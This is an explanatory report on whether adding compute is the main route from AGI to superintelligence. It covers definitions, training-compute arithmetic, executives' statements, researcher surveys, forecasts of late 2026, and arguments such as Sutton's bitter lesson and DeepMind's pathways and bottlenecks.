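# Whether more compute is the main route from AGI to superintelligence, and what the scaling evidence shows

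## What AGI, superintelligence and compute mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Compute is the amount of calculation used to produce or run an AI system. For more than a decade, developers have trained each generation of AI systems with far more compute than the one before, and several companies are now building expensive data centres with the aim of reaching superintelligence. Whether more compute is the main way from AGI to ASI depends partly on the evidence and partly on how the terms are defined, since under some definitions the answer is nearly automatic.

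### AGI and superintelligence

AGI and superintelligence have no agreed definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, offers a pair that suits this question well because it defines both the start and the end of the route. It defines AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the outset, because AI models already outperform people on many. In their view, current models lack generality.

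They equate this level with "competent" on a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a competent system on that scale reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. In specialised work, "median skilled adult" is a higher standard than "median human", since the median radiologist reads brain scans for a living and the median adult cannot read one at all. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead compares systems with a well-educated adult and scores them from 0% to 100%. The differences between these standards are small compared with the gap between any of them and ASI.

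Genewein and colleagues count a system as ASI only if it outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. That excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group in perhaps a tenth of the time. For a group of 20,000, that means surpassing 200,000 person-years of skilled work in about one year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could match any ASI by building one and asking it for the answer.

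Some AI results of 2026 already resemble the output of a large team. The same study mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. An ASI would also have to outdo whole fields of experts in biology, law, engineering and nearly everything else. The definition lets one ASI consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel. Compute therefore matters a good deal, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies.

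The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a lower bar. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best individual minds in practically every field, including social skills. It explicitly excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues, however, require an ASI to outperform organisations of this kind. A system that outdid every living scientist but not a whole research field would therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs. This makes a forecast of superintelligence hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster uses.

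OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic output: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the DeepMind definition because the system must outperform people and do so autonomously, but looser because it excludes tasks that nobody pays for. For some years the term also had contractual force. Under a clause in OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The agreement reportedly added a condition that the systems be able to earn early investors about $100 billion (The Decoder). The clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

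When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to judge for themselves, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", remarks that Siegler (2026) quotes from another outlet in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Genewein and colleagues (2026) treat AGI as still to come and report fairly broad agreement that present methods lack some of the ingredients. These views may not contradict each other, because definitions of AGI differ so much. The threshold for ASI is the same whether or not AGI has arrived. The rest of this report uses DeepMind's definitions of AGI and ASI unless it gives another.

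### Counting compute

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (parameters) that a computer combines with an input by multiplication and addition to produce an output. The input is text split into tokens, each about the length of a short word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text and other data. Computing the prediction is called the forward pass. The training software then measures the prediction's error, called the loss, and works backwards from it to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. This calculation is called the backward pass. Finally, the software adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

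Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, and running the model requires only forward passes.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the usual rules of thumb come from. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, 4N, because the computer has to find how the error depends on each parameter and also how it depends on the output of each earlier layer of the network. Together they make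 6N for every training token. With D training tokens, then:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- generation compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (FLOP/s), performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would finish in 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. The assumed speed per chip is about 40% of the 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. That share is reasonable because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

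The same calculation can be reversed to estimate FLOP from the machines used. The European Commission (2025) accepts two methods in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act: 6 × parameters × tokens for many language models, or number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × the share of the peak that the chips achieve. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compare the two methods on 23 estimates in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They find a difference of a factor of about 1.4, which hardly matters for a question about factors of ten and a thousand.

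Other omissions matter more. The 2N rule leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. Under the formulas of Kaplan and colleagues, a model the size of the example, with 83 layers and an internal width of 10,000, uses as much compute for this as for everything else once the text reaches 120,000 tokens. They could safely leave it out in 2020 because most of their runs used texts of 1,024 tokens. The rule also counts every parameter as active for every token. Many recent models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should be the number of active parameters.

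RL compute needs to be counted separately because the model must produce its attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned entirely by playing against itself, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, a ratio of more than 500 to 1. This used to matter little for language models, but Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have begun to match and overtake pretraining in compute use, so an estimate from 6 × N × D alone can now miss half of the total or more.

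FLOP also measure only the quantity of computation, not how much it improves a model. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. One late training step, which steered the model towards answers that a grader had preferred, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10²⁵ used to train the original model. The average score on a set of tests rose modestly, from 58.2 to 61.2.

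### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A developer with 10,000 chips and methods three times as efficient as those of the base year has the effective compute of 30,000 such chips.

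Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three factors. Each year, compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by about 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They call this estimate conservative and warn that the uncertainties in the factors compound.

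Only hardware and investment are physical compute. Together they multiply it by 3.75 a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth that the study cites for the largest training runs. Over a decade, physical compute would grow about 550,000 times at that rate, and algorithmic efficiency would grow about 59,000 times at 3 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, physical compute supplies 55% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms supply 45%. The study also cites a higher estimate for algorithms, about 6 times a year, which would raise their share to 58%. Which of the two contributes more therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is rather uncertain.

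Researchers measure the algorithmic factor at a level of performance that AI has already reached, for example by finding how much compute it now takes to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. A threefold saving at an old level may be worth more or less than three times as many chips at the frontier.

If "compute" means effective compute, a better algorithm counts as more compute, and "more compute" covers a large part of what anyone would call AI progress. The claim that more compute is the main route from AGI to superintelligence is then nearly true by definition. The claim is substantive when it concerns physical compute, meaning chips, the electricity to run them and the money to buy both.

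### Four uses of extra compute

A company that doubles its stock of chips can use them to train a larger model, let an existing model reason for longer, run more copies of it, or carry out more research experiments. These uses compete for the same chips and work in different ways.

A larger training run produces a new model. The developer uses the extra FLOP for more parameters, more data or more RL, and hopes the new model will be more capable on every task, including those nobody thought to train for. Longer reasoning leaves the parameters unchanged. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the compute required rises with the number of tokens. For the 100-billion-parameter model, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about five seconds on one of the chips above. This compute is needed again for every question, whereas a training run is done once.

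Running a copy of a model takes much less compute than training it. The cluster that trained the example model in 17 days could in theory generate 20 million tokens a second, enough for 200,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each. Real systems run fewer copies, because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Genewein and colleagues point out that no copy is more intelligent than the original, but they think a large organisation of copies could be much more capable than any one of them.

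Research experiments are the hardest of the four to see. Developers train many models, mostly small, just to find out which methods work, and the usual figures for a model's training compute leave these experiments out. The European Commission lets companies exclude exploratory research from the total they report, and Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring discarded experiments for the same purpose. The benefit appears later as algorithmic efficiency. Part of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms may therefore come from compute used in experiments, and a simple split between compute and algorithms would then give compute too little credit.

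### Three meanings of "main route"

Calling compute the main route to superintelligence can mean that compute is necessary, that it contributes more than any other factor, or that it is sufficient on its own. Evidence for one of these claims may not bear on the others.

More compute is necessary if no realistic path leads from AGI to ASI without a great deal more of it. A single counterexample would refute this, such as a group of AI systems doing AI research that reached ASI on a fixed stock of chips by improving the algorithms. More compute could also be necessary but play only a modest role. A company that cannot proceed without new data centres may still get most of its progress from better methods.

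Calling compute the largest contributor means that growth in physical compute accounts for more of the improvement from AGI to ASI than any other change does. This claim requires a way to divide the improvement among its causes. The 55-to-45 split above divides the growth of inputs but doesn't measure how much capability each input adds. It also leaves out data, which is neither chips nor algorithms.

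Compute alone is sufficient if developers could freeze their algorithms on the day AGI arrives, add chips and still get ASI. This is by far the strongest of the claims and the hardest to test, because frontier companies change their methods and hardware together. With frozen algorithms, a company could still use more compute to train a larger model, let it reason for longer and run more copies. Using compute for research experiments would not help, because applying any resulting improvement would change the algorithms.

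## What companies and researchers say about the route to superintelligence

Executives who promise superintelligence rarely say whether they consider more compute necessary, the largest contributor, or sufficient on its own, and several don't define superintelligence. Their statements still matter, partly because executives decide how many chips to buy, and partly because these statements are the main evidence for the claim that the industry has moved its goal from AGI to superintelligence.

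### The stated aim since January 2025

The shift in focus from AGI to superintelligence is usually dated to *Reflections*, a January 2025 post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define that sense, but predicted that superintelligent tools could speed up scientific discovery well beyond what people can do alone. *Time* noted that OpenAI had previously stressed that its mission was to build AGI, not superintelligence.

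Altman did not expect superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI. A month earlier, in remarks that Time also quotes, he had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less, with "a long continuation" from there to superintelligence. Two weeks after the post, he tried to calm his followers. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, reported that he dismissed rumours on X that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI as hype.

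In June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, founded a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*, described the move as a bet on unlimited capital, top talent and raw computing power. According to Fortune (2025), the division combined existing teams with one new unit that would work on the next generation of models. The existing teams were those that built Meta's Llama language models, its AI product teams and its long-standing research laboratory, FAIR.

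A month later Zuckerberg set out the aim in an open letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" because Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly so far. He did not define superintelligence, but he described an assistant, probably in a pair of glasses, that knows its owner well and helps with personal goals, creative projects and friendships. Such an assistant could be very useful without outperforming a large group of experts at anything.

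Microsoft followed on 6 November 2025 with a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that AGI is often seen as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond it. He aimed instead for "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems with limited autonomy that "tend towards the domain specific". His main example was medicine. He wrote that Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved 85% of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors reached about 20% at best. Like AlphaFold, such a system would count as neither AGI nor ASI under the DeepMind definitions.

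The timing also has a commercial explanation. Microsoft had earlier agreed not to pursue AGI as part of its partnership with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). The two companies then renegotiated, and Microsoft announced its superintelligence team soon afterwards. Suleyman rejected talk of a race to AGI, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the launch as an attempt to catch up in that race, so the same project was described in terms of both AGI and superintelligence.

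The older term, AGI, returned in September 2026, when Brockman ended the GPT-6 Astra briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios. In remarks that Gizmodo relayed from Wired, he suggested that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about that time. This fits fairly well with Altman's post of twenty months earlier, since a company that thinks it has reached AGI needs another goal, but less well with the idea that the industry had stopped caring about AGI.

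### The rebranding objection

A less flattering explanation is that the term "AGI" had worn out and companies wanted a new word for the same promise. There is a good deal of evidence for the first part. In the same month as *Reflections*, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and by August he was calling it "not a super-useful term". Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, collected similar retreats. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, both called AGI overhyped. Goldman connects the shift to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August and many people found a smaller advance than they had hoped.

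The list grew over the following months. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* adds Marc Benioff of Salesforce, who compared AGI marketing to hypnosis, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who did not expect AGI, as defined in his company's contract, any time soon. It also adds Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who disliked the term "AGI," and his colleague Daniela Amodei, who thought it was outdated.

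Most of these people did not adopt "superintelligence" instead. Ng, Benioff and Nadella were questioning big claims in general, and Dario Amodei preferred "powerful AI". The evidence that executives tired of "AGI" is much stronger than the evidence that they replaced it with a grander word. Among the companies described above, only Meta came close to replacing one term with the other. Zuckerberg had earlier committed it to "building full general intelligence", and in 2025 he gave much the same teams a new name and slogan.

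OpenAI's own usage is hard to reconcile with a rebranding campaign, because the company kept using the term "AGI". On the day Microsoft announced its team, OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), a policy statement that discusses superintelligence and never mentions AGI. But five weeks later, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman restated the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and added that within ten more years OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence". Nine months after that, OpenAI launched its most important product with Brockman's phrase "AGI era".

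Superintelligence was already an ambition before 2025. Time reports that Altman wrote about the dangers of "superhuman machine intelligence" in 2015, and that in 2023 OpenAI described the first AGI as one point along a continuum of intelligence. OpenAI had a team for steering superintelligent systems, which it disbanded in 2024 after both leaders left. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company Safe Superintelligence the same year. The main change in 2025 was that large companies began telling the public and investors that they were actively building superintelligence.

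The critics also disagree about the motive. Gizmodo argues that executives backed away from AGI because language models cannot reach it. That was easier to believe before the mathematical results of 2026, although those results do not establish that the models have the generality AGI requires. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Goldman that Altman was playing down the term to avoid regulation. This may explain why a company would stop saying "AGI", but it hardly explains why it would start saying "superintelligence", which sounds more alarming to a regulator, and describe the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic".

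On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, so it would include an ordinary spam filter. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, noted that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

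Some politicians resisted the rebrand. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new term for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". Because of the rebrand, the term's use in a US government document after September 2026 doesn't indicate how capable a system is or what its developer is trying to build. Counts of how often people use the term would also jump for reasons unrelated to research.

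### A few companies or a whole field

OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence are among the companies that have made superintelligence an explicit goal. They are large or well funded, but they don't represent the whole research field, and even leading developers have only partly shifted their focus from AGI to superintelligence. In August 2025, Goldman found that executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still described themselves as "AGI-pilled", insider slang for believing that AGI is close or, more mildly, that models will keep improving. DeepMind's best-known leaders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, still give their forecasts in terms of AGI. DeepMind researchers also wrote *From AGI to ASI*, so there is clearly interest there in what follows AGI, but it has not replaced AGI as a goal.

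Many researchers in the wider field had not adopted AGI as a goal. The best evidence is a survey of 475 people in the field, most of them academics, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published with its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. In the survey, 77% of respondents prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Since fewer than a quarter favoured pursuing AGI directly, researchers as a whole can't have moved on from AGI to superintelligence in any strong sense.

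The most widely quoted figure on scaling comes from the same survey, in which 76% of respondents said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. This bears mainly on the claim that scaling is sufficient. Someone who believes that AGI needs one new idea and a thousand times more compute would have answered "unlikely", and so would someone who believes that compute hardly matters.

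The question's wording was also ambiguous. In early 2025, "current approaches" could mean only pretraining ever larger models on text, or it could include the reinforcement learning and long reasoning that OpenAI had introduced to the public the previous autumn. Respondents who took the narrower meaning were rejecting a method that developers were already changing. The question also covered only AGI. A researcher could consistently doubt that scaling would lead to AGI and still expect extra compute to drive most of the progress from AGI to superintelligence, once somebody had found what was missing.

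The survey also predates the advances of 2026. Its respondents had not seen what the newer methods could do, so the 76% figure is weak evidence of what the field thinks today. Even if Brockman is right that AGI has arrived, that would not prove the 76% wrong, because OpenAI has changed its methods as well as its scale since the survey.

An older, larger survey is less informative about the route. In 2023, more than 2,700 AI researchers collectively estimated a 10% chance that AI could outperform people on every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Time reports the 2027 estimate as covering most tasks, a looser standard than the survey used. These estimates are about timing, and a distant date is compatible with any view of what compute contributes.

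### Who gives compute the credit

Zuckerberg has linked chips to superintelligence most directly. In a July 2025 post quoted by Quartz, he promised to put "hundreds of billions of dollars into compute to build superintelligence" and named two giant data centres, Prometheus and Hyperion. In January 2026 he created a top-level organisation called Meta Compute to secure power and chips for decades. He wrote that the way Meta engineers and finances its infrastructure "will become a strategic advantage".

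Even Zuckerberg did not act as if compute were enough. In the same months, Meta was offering AI researchers pay packages worth many millions of dollars (Cyprus Mail, 2025). If Meta had expected to reach superintelligence with its existing methods and more chips alone, it would have had little reason to offer so much to people who might invent better methods. This suggests he believes that compute and researchers are both scarce and that Meta needs more of each.

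At a conference in June 2026, Greg Brockman suggested that the laboratory with the most compute would win in the end, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. His claim is about inference compute and market share, not superintelligence. It assumes that models from the leading laboratories keep improving quickly and at about the same pace. If so, no company stays ahead for long on quality, and the winner is the one with enough chips to serve its customers. Brockman estimated that perhaps 10 or 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT, and expected there would never be enough compute to meet demand. The assumption that rivals with different amounts of compute improve at about the same pace counts slightly against the idea that compute decides how capable a model becomes.

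OpenAI has credited compute more directly for past progress. Looking back on the company's research results of 2017, Altman wrote in *Ten years* that it had known it would have to scale up each of them "with massive computational power". In that account, the ideas came first and compute multiplied their value. In its policy statement of November 2025, OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen about fortyfold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar improves by only about 1.5 times a year, so if both figures are roughly right, cheaper hardware explains a small part of the fall. Better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins would have to explain the rest.

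Sutskever, who did much to make scaling respectable, holds nearly the opposite view to Zuckerberg. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He accepted that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but did not believe it would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. A model can excel at a hard test and then fail at a simple task, and it needs vastly more examples than a person to learn a skill. In his view, more of the same training will not fix this, and nobody yet knows how to.

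He also argued that finding the answer may not require the largest computers. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the work that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 chips from 2017. These are good examples of discoveries that took little compute, but they are weaker evidence about how much compute it takes to turn a discovery into a frontier model. Both designs became famous because they kept improving as developers gave them more compute.

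Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, has argued for years that scaling up language models will not produce even human-level AI. He says that text captures little about the world, and that a system that learns by predicting words lacks a model of physical reality, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He would replace such systems with ones that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what happens in the world. If he is right, compute spent on today's language models does little to bring superintelligence closer. His alternative would probably still need a lot of chips, however, because it would have to learn from enormous quantities of video.

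Hassabis stands between the two camps. In December 2025 he said that developers had to push the scaling of current systems to the maximum, because scaling would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two further breakthroughs would also be needed. He thus treats more compute as necessary but probably not sufficient, and leaves open how much it will contribute.

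### The forecasts of late 2026

Forecasts from the autumn of 2026 reflect progress made after the surveys. Patel's forecast attracted attention because he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, he wrote that he now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

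The weak point in Patel's forecast is the step from mathematics to other fields. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, so a model can try many approaches and learn from the ones that work. Testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on thousands of chips, and testing a new drug takes even longer. The forecast also describes something less than ASI as defined here, since it compares AI with individual experts.

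Ege Erdil, who has researched the economics of AI, is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He had explained his longer timelines on Patel's podcast in 2025. He argued that AI had gained its main new abilities while training compute grew by many orders of magnitude, and that several important abilities were still missing. Compute, he said, could not keep growing at that pace much beyond 2030. Giving compute a central role can therefore lead a forecaster to expect a long wait. Erdil and Patel disagree mainly about whether automated AI researchers could keep up the pace of progress once the supply of chips slows down.

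Legg and Hassabis are forecasting AGI, an earlier milestone than superintelligence. In November 2026, according to Digg, Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is close to the definition of AGI used here. Legg has said that he formed this view in the early 2000s, after Ray Kurzweil's writing persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. It is probably the purest example of a forecast derived from compute, and it has held up well enough that Legg has barely had to move the date. If the trend leads to AGI on schedule, progress may or may not continue at the same speed afterwards.

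In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two or three years. He sets a higher standard for AGI than Legg does, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Solving problems posed by other people would not be enough to pass. Neither he nor Legg was predicting when superintelligence would arrive.

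Altman once wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away; 3,000 days is a little over eight years. He later said OpenAI was almost certain to build it within ten years, which means by the end of 2035. He gave no calculation for either prediction, and he did not define superintelligence in the first, so that prediction can't be checked.

### How much weight the statements can bear

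Nearly everyone quoted here has a stake in what people believe about compute. Meta can fund enormous data centres from its advertising business, and Zuckerberg says compute is a strategic advantage. Sutskever and LeCun run younger companies that cannot match that spending, and both say that ideas matter more. They may all be sincere, since people who believe in scale tend to work at companies with the most chips, and people who don't are more willing to leave. But because their views match their interests, a list of famous names on each side adds little to the arguments those people give.

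Modest claims can also serve a speaker's interests. A late date for AGI suited Nadella because of the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, so his doubts about AGI may be less candid than they look coming from an investor with a great deal at stake. Hassabis's view that breakthroughs may still be needed deserves somewhat more weight, because Google has as much reason as anyone to tell investors that its data centres are enough. Suleyman's admission about safety also deserves somewhat more weight. He wrote, in the essay announcing his superintelligence team, that nobody he had met could say how to guarantee that such a system would be safe.

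Companies' spending is better evidence of their beliefs than their speeches, but the same spending can fit different beliefs. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that Meta's investors saw superintelligence as a way to get better products and more advertising. When Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, one analyst thought the message was aimed at investors and employees (Goldman, 2026, *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant*). OpenAI already needs chips to serve its existing customers. A company would build many of the same data centres even if it expected only a large market for ordinary AI. Spending far more on training and research than its foreseeable products could repay would be stronger evidence that a company expects superintelligence.

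Insiders at AI laboratories see unreleased models, failed experiments and the returns on their latest training runs that outsiders don't, so their expectations for the next year or so deserve attention. Their advantage shrinks over longer forecasts. They have no private measurements of the progression from AGI to superintelligence, because no laboratory has yet built a system close to superintelligence.

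## Theoretical reasons why more compute might or might not be enough

Any argument about the whole route from AGI to ASI has to rest partly on theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), the DeepMind study that supplied the definitions used here, contains the fullest such argument. It describes four pathways, only one of which is adding compute, and seven bottlenecks that might slow or stop progress along them.

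### Four pathways and seven bottlenecks

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more compute, and letting the finished models reason for longer, as developers already do. A paradigm shift would replace today's methods with quite different ones, such as a new kind of network or a new way to train it. In the collective pathway, many AGI systems work together as people do in companies and markets, and the group becomes superintelligent even though none of its members is. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.

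Developers can pursue all four pathways at once, and progress on one often helps the others. If AI researchers find a more efficient algorithm, for example, every use of the chips benefits. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect gains from the pathways to multiply rather than just add up. This makes it hard to credit ASI to any one cause, since compute would contribute to all four.

Scaling is the only pathway with enough past data to support a forecast. Researchers have about a decade of figures on training compute and how performance changed with it. For the other pathways, nobody can extrapolate the next paradigm shift from the last one, no large collectives of AGI systems exist, and AI has never fully automated its own research. Forecasters have good reason to rely on compute because it is the easiest cause to measure, but that isn't evidence that it is the most important.

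The seven bottlenecks, with the replies that Genewein and colleagues suggest, are these:

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new training data | AI-generated data, simulations, methods that need less data |
| Cost and resources | Investment, chips and energy cannot grow fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient chips and algorithms |
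| Limits of neural networks | Pretrained networks never reach AGI, even with later training and tools | New methods, perhaps found with the help of AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | More and better AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Collectives, or learning from direct interaction with the world |
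| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability far above human level | Tests that AI builds, AI assistance for human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead governments to limit AI | Economic and military competition |

More compute would help with some of these obstacles, for example by generating some of the missing data, but it wouldn't remove others, such as government restrictions. It could also help as research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. If they are as capable as human researchers, they could make up for the extra thinking required. They would help less with experiments,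 which need their own chips or have to wait for physical processes.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program and get a quick improvement, but later a more general method that uses far more compute outperforms it.

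Sutton argues that compute keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving, while built-in knowledge helps once and may later get in the way. He thinks two kinds of method, search and learning, can use compute without any apparent limit. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About 20 years later, programs had similar success at Go by combining search with self-play, which means learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

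Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to intelligence in general. Learning is a search through possible explanations of the data, and planning is a search through possible futures. If intelligence is largely search, more compute means more intelligence. There is no obvious reason for this to stop at the human level, and it did not stop there in chess or Go.

Sutton's cases are good evidence that compute is necessary and that, over the long run, it contributes more than hand-built knowledge. But they are only weak evidence that compute is sufficient, because in each case somebody first had to find a method that could use it. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, would play better chess with a modern data centre, but it still could not recognise speech. Chess and Go also have exact rules and a clear winner, unlike most human work.

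### Speed, numbers and quality

Digital minds have several advantages over human minds, and these grow with compute. Today's models can already read several books in seconds. With more compute, a system can think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and hold much more in working memory. Because it is software, its owner can pause it, move it to better hardware, or copy it along with everything it has learned. Copies can also share what they learn. If a thousand of them each practise a different task, engineers can average the changes to their parameters and apply the average to every copy.

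Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three kinds of superintelligence that help to sort these advantages. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

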